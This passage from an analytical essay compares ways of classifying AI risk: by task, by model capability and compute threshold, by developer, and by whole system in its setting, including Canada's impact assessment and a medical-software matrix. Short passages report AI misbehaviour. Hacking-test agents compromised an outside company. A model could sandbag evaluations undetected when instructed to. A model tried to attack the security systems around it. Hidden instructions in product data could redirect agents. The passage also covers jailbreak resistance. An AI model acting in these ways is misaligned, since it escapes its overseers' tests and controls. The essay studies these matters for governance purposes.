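The clinic can't tell from a score of 4 what to check for. La Malfa and colleagues provide more detail with their 8,356 risk scenarios, which they sorted into 15 categories. These are the five largest categories.

| Category | Share of scenarios | High or critical severity | Arise when AI assists a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 88% | 69% |
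| Capability erosion | 21.3% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 60% | 17% |
| Defective outputs | 8.0% | 35% | 57% |
| Reputational risks | 6.2% | 55% | 28% |

In most of the erroneous actions, an agent misreads data or a situation, or gives bad advice. Only 57 scenarios in the whole collection involve invented information, which is probably the failure people most associate with language models.

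In more than two-thirds of the erroneous actions in these scenarios, a person is present and acts on the flawed output. This doesn't support the many policies that treat AI that assists a worker as the safe option. Capability erosion is slower, and includes 1,420 scenarios in which workers gradually stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. That is a problem for Gao and Huang's cap, which makes the worker a reviewer of high-risk tasks, because the reviewer may be paying much less attention after a year.

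Gradual loss of skill is also awkward for task classification in general. Asking what happens if an output is wrong is a good way to find erroneous actions, but a secretary who is slowly forgetting how to spot a misdirected result hasn't produced a wrong output yet. La Malfa and colleagues therefore recommend fail-safes, audit trails and incident response plans for automated tasks, but regular tests of workers' skills and a protected right to overrule the agent for assisted tasks.

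The percentages aren't real-world frequencies, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. The workers' 450 validation assessments covered only about 100 different scenarios, because the workers came from ten roles and everyone in a role assessed the same ten scenarios. None of the ten questions they were asked was about severity, so the labels "high" and "critical" depend on the small model that wrote the scenarios.

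### How bad the failures are

Evidence from finished work is scarcer but more useful. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, tests AI models on tasks that experienced professionals created from their own work. Other experts then compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

Other experts rated how bad GPT-5's work was in a sample of the comparisons it lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of the total, were for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

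GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If none of its winning work was catastrophic, slightly under 2% of all its output was. That share is small, but the resulting losses depend heavily on the task. The average task took $361 worth of a professional's time. Having GPT-5 try first, with an expert reviewing the result and redoing it if necessary, saved about $55. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 2% of outputs are catastrophic and the reviewer misses one in 20 of them, one task in 1,000 ends badly, and an average loss of more than $55,000 outweighs the saving. A wrong diagnosis could easily cause a loss that large, which a bad slide deck rarely will.

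GDPval probably understates how often models fail in an office, because its prompts contain all the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that require personal data, so a bank can't learn much from it about screening customers.

Newer models fail less often, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading the task or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the erroneous attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight agents from other companies, the figures were 52% and 47%. A reviewer can find a broken formula by recalculating the sheet, but has to go back to the source to find a misread instruction. These results fit the scenarios in La Malfa and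 colleagues' collection, where misreading is far more common than invention.

Failed work can also look nearly finished. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace, where they failed 2,483 of 4,943 tasks but earned partial credit on 1,351 of those failures. About a fifth of the collaboration errors involved the wrong target, such as replying on the wrong channel or leaving some recipients off a message. Sending a laboratory result to the wrong physician is the same kind of mistake.

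In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can depart from what its user expects. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than measured detection rates. But if they are right, users tend to catch failures less often in tasks where failures are severe, and a scheme based only on severity will underestimate how much expected harm differs between tasks.

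#### Rating single actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) assesses risk at a level smaller than the task: the tool call, which is a single action such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Customers' agents made these calls in late 2025 and early 2026.

Most of the actions were low-risk. Sending meeting reminders had an average risk score of 1.7, compared with 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records and 4.8 for moving reactive chemicals in laboratories. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, took 80% of the actions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. These figures support putting controls on particular actions, because a rule that applied to every action would mostly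 restrict low-risk ones.

If companies leave supervision to habit, people may check the easy work instead of the work that needs it most. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in very simple tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Complexity isn't the same as risk, though, and approving every step of a long task is impractical.

The averages are weighted towards programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions. Anthropic also had to rate each action in isolation. The researchers couldn't tell, for example, whether a financial trade placed by an agent was executed, or whether a person reviewed an agent's work afterwards.

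### Two uses of the same tariff code

A task description can leave out the same information. Suppose a retailer and an importer both use the best agent from Lan and colleagues' test. The retailer's planners use the agent's codes to estimate the duty on products they might buy next year, and a customs broker will classify anything they do buy. The importer's software puts the codes straight into its customs declarations.

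Both companies use AI to assign a tariff code to a product, with the same inputs and the same error rate. Suppose the AI makes the $225,000 mistake from the earlier penalty example. The retailer's estimate is too low until the broker corrects it. The importer underpays its duty and may face a penalty, and if the product is the tattoo cream, a medicine could also miss its regulatory check. A scheme that gives the task a single risk class will be too strict for the retailer or too lax for the importer.

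This is a serious objection to using O\*NET's descriptions as they stand, and a stronger one to using its activities, which are broader. More detail about the work itself wouldn't help, because a more precise description, such as "Assign a ten-digit code using the chapter notes and past rulings", still fits both companies.

### Adding what the description leaves out

Defenders of task classification can reply that a more detailed task description can also state who receives the output, how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could undo it.

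| | Retailer's estimate | Importer's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The company's own planners | The customs authority |
| Severity | A poor purchasing decision | Unpaid duty and penalties, or an unchecked medicine |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct before the company places an order | The importer can pay the duty later, but can't undo an injury to a customer |
| Class | Low | Medium, or high for products that may need a permit |

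The two companies now have different tasks, and their classes differ because of facts that each company knows. Classifying by task still doesn't require studying the whole company. The importer has to know where its codes go, but it doesn't have to assess every tool and permission the agent has.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act already classifies partly by task, since it treats preparing material for an official differently from recommending a decision. A company could go further and choose its controls according to how severe a mistake would be and whether it could be reversed. If a mistake is severe but reversible, the company might check a sample of outputs every week. If it is severe and irreversible, somebody has to check the output before anyone acts on it.

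I think the reply mostly succeeds, but it makes the scheme more work to build and maintain. A medical secretary has 15 tasks in O\*NET. Dividing each task by three possible recipients and two levels of reversibility could produce 90 entries, although most of the combinations would never occur. The entries also go out of date, for instance when a government raises a duty.

A vendor also can't complete the description alone, because it may not know whether a customer will use a code for planning or for a declaration. It could publish a provisional class for each likely use and let the customer confirm which applies. The description would still not reflect the gradual loss of attention that La Malfa and colleagues warn about, unless someone regularly tests whether reviewers are catching mistakes.

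### Tariff codes, sanctions lists and consent forms by task

With fuller descriptions, a task scheme would divide the three test tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Main harm from a mistake | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a tariff code for an internal estimate | A poor plan | Low |
| Assign a code for a customs declaration | Unpaid duty, penalties or a missed product check | Medium to high |
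| Compare customers' names with a sanctions list | Payments to a listed party | High |
| Decide whether an alert is a real match | A blocked customer or a cleared trafficker | High |
| Reword a finished consent form | A risk that sounds milder than it is | Medium |
| Choose which risks a consent form includes | An operation that the patient would have refused | High |

For sanctions screening, classifying by task improves on classifying by role because it treats comparing names as a separate task, which draws attention to missed matches like Apple's. The bank could then test the software with altered spellings of listed names and make sure that it loads the entire list, which Starling's system didn't do.

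Gao and Huang's table would work badly for the same task. A missed match can lead to legal action, which scores 4 for risk, and a bank that fears losing its licence might choose 5. The index would then be 0.3 or zero. But banks have to automate the comparison, because no staff could compare every customer and payment with the whole list by hand. A high risk class should therefore require more testing and better checks, but it needn't require a person in charge of each comparison.

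Classifying by task separates rewording a consent form from choosing which risks to list on it. A hospital could let an AI assistant reword forms if someone compares each new version with the original, and require a surgeon to write or approve the list of risks. Neither the EU's list nor a class based on the surgeon's role makes this distinction. The hospital would still have to decide whether choosing the risks is one task or several, since the stakes vary widely between procedures.

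## The case for classifying by model capability

Classifying by sector, role or task works only if whoever assigns the risk class knows what people are using the AI for. A hospital, an importer and a bank may all do their paperwork with the same language model, while someone else could secretly use it to break into a power company's computers. Classifying by capability starts from what the model could do for anyone with access to it, so it also covers uses that people hide.

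Classifying by model capability also assigns the work to the developer, who is best able to do it. A hospital can't easily find out whether the model behind its office assistant could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it couldn't retrain the model if the answer were yes. The developer can do both, and one set of tests serves every customer.

### Dangers that a list of uses misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators could write an adequate list of uses for the most advanced models. Legislators would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance, although future models may enable kinds of scientific, commercial and military work that don't exist yet. Some dangers also arise in training, before there is any use to classify. If a model has learned to deceive people, a rule for its users won't help much,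 because they have no good way to detect the deception and may be its victims.

If drafters respond by making the rule very broad, it catches harmless uses instead. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services, including small decisions along the way. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who used a language model to help write a job description might have had to complete an impact assessment.

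AI can do harm even without being deployed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety announcement, describes how AI agents taking a test of hacking ability compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Nobody had sold these agents to a customer or given them a job, so there was no sector, role or office task to classify. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

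### Thresholds based on training compute

The simplest way to guess how capable a model will be is to count the floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) used to train it. The EU AI Act uses this count to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A model is in this class if suitable tests show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

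These rules have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the postponed duties for high-risk uses are due to start. California has a similar law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As signed in September 2025, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both took effect in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules broadly agree on how developers should manage risk, for instance by assessing dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety plan, but differ on what to govern.

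#### A worked estimate

For most language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to improve it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

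6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

A training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations equals 90% of the EU threshold and 9% of California's. It would take about 26 days on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed.

But the estimate covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that this later work takes 10–20% of all training compute. At 15%, the total comes to 1.06 × 10²⁵, so the model is over the EU threshold only if the refinement counts.

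Measuring training compute raises many questions like this, such as whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or the compute used to generate artificial training data with another model. The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines for general-purpose models to training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work and abandoned versions, because a narrower rule would let developers leave substantial parts of the process out of the total.

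#### How well compute predicts danger

Better accounting wouldn't help if training compute stopped tracking capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small version outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to reason, so a model's capability can depend on how much its user spends on running it. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

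A fixed threshold will also eventually cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and a level that only a few companies can reach today will be ordinary in a few years. California's legislature tried to address this in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, by adding a requirement that the computing power used for training cost at least $100 million. There is also no research showing that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of the bill chose the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

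These are good reasons not to treat a compute figure as a measure of danger. The figure is more useful for deciding which developers have to test their models, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure without knowing much about biology or hacking. The EU rule works partly like this. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the class, and the Commission can still add a smaller model if it proves unusually capable.

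### Thresholds based on tests

Developers measure dangerous abilities more directly under their own safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The developer defines an ability that would call for stronger protection, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability and adds safeguards if the results meet that definition.

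Capability tests are sometimes inconclusive. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. If the models turn out to be harmless, the companies will have classified them too high, but classifying a dangerous model too low could be far worse.

#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

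In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one level below Critical. After more tests, including expert assessments against a well-protected browser and operating system, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

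The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested all three models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had stronger security than the one in the institute's April test and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

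| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute considers these results consistent with the Critical rating. The results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of how often an attack on a real company would succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public can't do.

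*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside tester, reports a large improvement but a clearer limit on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. This is consistent with the other results, because a model could find its way through a well-built company network and still fail against the best-protected products. But it means the rating depends heavily on how much protection a target needs to count as "well-protected".

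#### Safeguards after the rating

A Critical rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, so adding them doesn't lower the class. Safeguards determine who can use the dangerous abilities. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its refusals. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

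A refusal rate of 91.5% isn't enough protection by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI therefore uses further safeguards, including automatic misuse checks and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. Judging the danger to the public from the rating alone would leave out all these safeguards.

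#### Models that underperform on tests

A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may have had poor tools or too little time, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers instructed Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without their monitors noticing.

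OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this unprompted, and its other tests found that the model followed safety restrictions more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But a capability scheme depends on low scores as well as high ones, because a low score lets a developer release a model with fewer safeguards. Evidence for a low classification will usually be weaker than evidence for a high one.

Developers also set most of these thresholds themselves and can change them. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that in the past two years the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made. It also argues that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks.

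#### Capability is only part of the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the frameworks set thresholds for capability, which is a source of risk, and none for the risk itself. They propose estimating the harm from each type of attack with four numbers:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

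Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack four times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The yearly harm is $20 million. If a new model doubles the success rate, the harm doubles to $40 million. If the model also makes the attack so easy that 200 groups attempt it, the harm rises to $160 million.

Testers can learn something about the success rate by running the model on a simulated network, but they can't observe how many groups will start attacking because of the model. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate such numbers and express the result as a range. They acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to check the estimates against. A capability threshold avoids this guesswork, which helps when a developer has to decide about a release within weeks. But two models with the same rating could do very different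 amounts of damage if one is open to everybody and the other only to 50 vetted security firms.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on the company that develops the models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example, and a legislature could base the threshold on spending on computing power instead.

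Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators can track a company's spending even when they can't follow a new training method. A high spending threshold would cover perhaps five to ten companies in the United States and exempt start-ups.

They compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so many banking rules depend on features of the bank, such as its size. An AI system that hundreds of millions of people use is more like the bank's products, because people keep finding ways to attack it and the developer has to keep watching for new attacks.

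Rules for the developer can also cover dangers that a test of one model wouldn't reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

If a bad test result brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to run the test, or not to look very hard. A spending threshold would also ease this problem, because a company covered on the basis of its budget has the same legal status whatever its tests find. This may be the best argument for the proposal, since outsiders currently depend on developers to look for problems with their own products.

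Spending is also a rough proxy, though. A small company could adapt a powerful open model for far less than $1 billion and stay outside the rules. A company's budget also doesn't indicate which of its models need restricted access. OpenAI would be a regulated developer whether it released Astra or a small model for sorting email, so someone would still have to test each model to choose its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-level scheme might include some requirements for particular models. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, using compute to select models and revenue to select the developers with the most duties.

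### A weak model can write the worse consent form

None of these thresholds helps much with a consent form. In an invented example, a weak model leaves a serious risk out of one form in 20, and a strong model out of one in 200. The surgeon notices half of the omissions, and each one that reaches a patient does 1,000 units of harm on average. The expected harm is 25 units per form with the weak model and 2.5 with the strong one. Yet the strong model may be rated Critical while the weak one falls below every threshold.

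An omission is equally severe with either model, because the patient may agree to an operation they would have refused. The stronger model mainly lowers the error rate, and perhaps changes how carefully the surgeon reads. If the surgeon gets used to good forms and notices only one omission in ten, the expected harm from the strong model rises to 4.5 units, which is still less than a fifth of the harm from the weak one.

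One problem is that "capability" can mean either a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or general ability. Developers' thresholds concern the dangerous abilities, and a model's score on those is very weak evidence of whether it can list the risks of thyroid surgery. General ability is also an unreliable guide to performance on a specialised task. In Yuvraj and Devarakonda's test, an open model trained on old customs rulings assigned tariff codes more accurately than GPT-5-Thinking.

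Defenders of capability classes can accept all this, because they designed the classes for severe misuse and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that nobody can effectively stop. Ordinary mistakes at work need other rules, and a country can have both kinds. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a powerful general-purpose model has duties because of what the model can do, and the provider of a high-risk system built on that model has separate duties because of the system's intended use.

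This division makes sense because each organization can check something the other can't. OpenAI can test whether Astra could attack a network, and the hospital can find out whether a surgeon in Leeds has stopped reading the consent forms. However, this reply means accepting that capability can't be the only unit of classification, since a government that classified only by capability would have no rule for the consent form, however many patients it misled.

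### The three test tasks on a powerful model

Under a capability scheme, assigning tariff codes, screening names and drafting consent forms all get the same class if they run on the same model. An importer that assigns tariff codes with GPT-6 Astra is using a Critical model. A competitor might use a small model trained on customs rulings, which is probably below every threshold. If both tools assign the same wrong code to the same product, the customs authority loses the same duty.

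A bank could lower its screening tool's class by switching to a smaller model, and might lose little accuracy, since smaller models did nearly as well as large ones in Allen and Hatfield's test. But classifying the tool by capability would not have helped with Apple's missed match or Starling's incomplete list, because neither problem would show up in a test for dangerous capabilities.

Classifying by model capability catches risks that the other schemes miss. A retailer's tool for estimating duty on future purchases is low-risk when classified by task, because a wrong tariff code only upsets a plan. But if the tool is an agent running on Astra inside the retailer's network, it gives a model that can break into well-protected networks a place inside that one. Somebody might hide instructions in a product description, and a capable agent that followed them could do far more damage than a weak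 one.

OpenAI's tests suggest that this is less likely with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was significantly more resistant to hidden instructions. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The retailer would still be wise to limit what the agent can access, but the task's low risk class wouldn't have given the retailer any reason to do so.

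The safeguards for a Critical model can also disrupt clerical work. OpenAI warns that its monitoring may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity and some long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent to the model by another company's software stops. Suppose a bank rescreens 100,000 customers overnight and the job stops after 60,000. A listed customer among the other 40,000 produces no alert, and the results may look normal in the morning unless someone counts the names checked.

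## The case for classifying the whole system in its setting

Classifying the whole system lets an assessor consider everything that determines expected harm, including permissions and checks. For example, a powerful model's monitoring can halt a bank's overnight rescreening of customers because the job looks suspicious. The analysts then review every alert the tool has raised, but some customers are never checked. Every part of the system has worked as intended, so an assessor who approved the model, the task and the analysts' role separately could miss this gap.

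In an invented example, a bank's ordinary software raises alerts on payments and a language model judges which alerts are real matches. Out of 200 real matches a year, the model mistakes four for false alarms. If the model only advises an analyst, who catches nine in ten of its mistakes, the bank wrongly releases 0.4 payments a year. If the model can release payments itself, the bank wrongly releases four. The expected harm is ten times as high, although the model, the task and the sector are the same. It also depends on the user, because an analyst with 300 alerts to clear before five o'clock might catch only half of the mistakes, and the bank would then wrongly release two payments a year.

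### Two arguments about safety and context

Safety engineers have long assessed whole systems in their settings. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to a whole system and not to its parts. An inspector can't tell whether a plant is safe just by establishing that one of its valves is reliable.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The likely cause was a false signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers hadn't accounted for how they would interact. She therefore treats safety as a control problem, and counts managers, operators and procedures as parts of the system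 that has to maintain safety.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this tradition "downstream" safety. People who assess a self-driving car, for instance, consider the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Research on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", and deals with dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

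In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument, which is mainly about misuse. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text can be ordinary. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

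Leveson argues that well-meaning people can cause an accident even when every part of a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the information to tell a good purpose from a bad one. Leveson's argument gives more support to classifying whole systems, because a bank that fears an accident has good reason to describe its system honestly, whereas a phisher won't fill in a risk assessment.

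Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim by leaving accidents to other writers and accepting that studying models makes sense when the danger is that people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. An incomplete consent form poses a similar danger, so a hospital still needs to know how often its model leaves out a risk. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting.

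Their essay is out of date in one respect. They judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in finding software flaws automatically. They also wanted early warning of AI that could carry out a complex attack from start to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't an open model, but its results in the AI Security Institute's test mean that a model's capabilities now matter more to a system's risk than they did in 2024, when the essay was written.

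### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments already classify whole systems. Before a department uses software to make or support an administrative decision (one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests), it must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The current version has 65 questions about risk (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). The table gives a typical question from each area, based on the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

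| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the project attract intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Can the department grant, monitor and revoke access? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm keep learning as people use it? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern benefits, permits, jobs or policing? |
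| Impact | 20 | 52 | Could anyone reverse the effects of the decision? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |

The total, out of 169, determines which of four levels applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the requirements for each level, and those below come from its 2023 text.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Human decision | Approval |
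|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Not required | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | Not required | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A department also answers 41 questions about how it manages the risks, such as whether it keeps an audit trail and lets people challenge decisions. If it gets at least 80% of the 77 available points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. In one assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, this deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46.

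The deduction can change the level. In the current version, a risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision. Good safeguards do reduce risk, but the deduction only starts at 62 points for safeguards, so a single point could remove the human decision-maker.

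Two completed assessments, both based on an older version of the questionnaire, show how much the setting can matter. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), Canada's immigration department (IRCC) assessed tools that sort work permit applications. The tools follow rules that staff wrote and use no machine learning. They can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anybody, and an officer makes the final decision. The tools scored 52 points and reached Level II, partly because the department judged the stakes to be very high.

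Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model that predicts whether recalculating a person's unemployment benefit would change it. The department wanted to close the cases in which the model predicted no change and let officers concentrate on the others. The model scored 30 points and stayed at Level I. Classifying the two systems by technology would probably have put the machine learning model in the higher class.

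But the lower score is open to question. Of its 30 points, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the model used personal information. The department described the model as supporting an officer, which added two points, although officers would check only a random selection of the cases it predicted would not change. The model correctly identified cases with no change 90% of the time, and in the worst case someone would miss out on a higher benefit.

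Adding up points can therefore hide an important permission, because whether a system decides or only advises is one question out of 65. An old assessment form from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave three points to a system that replaced a human decision, fewer than the four the benefits model got for connecting to other computer systems.

The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. On a literal reading, a team that doesn't know how long a decision's effects would last should answer that they will probably be brief. A team can therefore get a lower score by not knowing the answer. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until somebody finds out.

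Still, the questionnaire covers systems that a list of uses might leave out. CBSA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) assesses the system that Canada's border agency uses to calculate import duties and flag shipments that may break the rules. Staff can override it in every case. The EU's high-risk list mostly excludes this kind of customs work. But the Canadian directive applies only to government departments, so an importer that uses AI to choose its own tariff codes doesn't have to assess anything.

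### The matrix for medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a much shorter method for classifying medical software. It requires only two judgements: how serious the patient's situation is, and how much the software's output contributes to the decision about care. Category IV is the highest.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs a clinician |
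|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses an acute stroke from a brain scan is in category IV. Software that only gathers the patient's earlier scans for a neurologist to read is in category II, even though the patient is in just as much danger. Software that diagnoses a minor skin condition is also in category II. A manufacturer can apply the matrix in an afternoon, and a regulator can see which judgement put the product in its category.

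However, the matrix covers only part of the setting. It leaves out error rates and the number of patients affected, and the manufacturer makes the two judgements it does require from the software's intended use. The scan-gathering software would therefore stay in category II even if a hospital's neurologists gradually stopped opening the scans. The matrix is perhaps best used as a first filter, because those two judgements are enough to show that a product needs a closer look.

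### The ARC framework for AI agents

An AI agent can take actions as well as give advice, so its permissions need more attention. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a method for companies to classify the agents they build. An assessor scores the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as what it can do, which systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. The assessor also chooses one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

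The scores lead to one of three tiers:

- Tier 3 (high) if any dimension scores 3, or if the autonomy level is L5
- Tier 2 (medium) if the highest score is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5
- Tier 1 (low) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5

Under these rules, the average never helps to separate the low tier from the medium one, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. An agent must score 1 on every dimension to be in Tier 1, and a single 2 puts it in Tier 2 whatever its average. The tier is in effect the highest score on any dimension, unless the autonomy level raises it.

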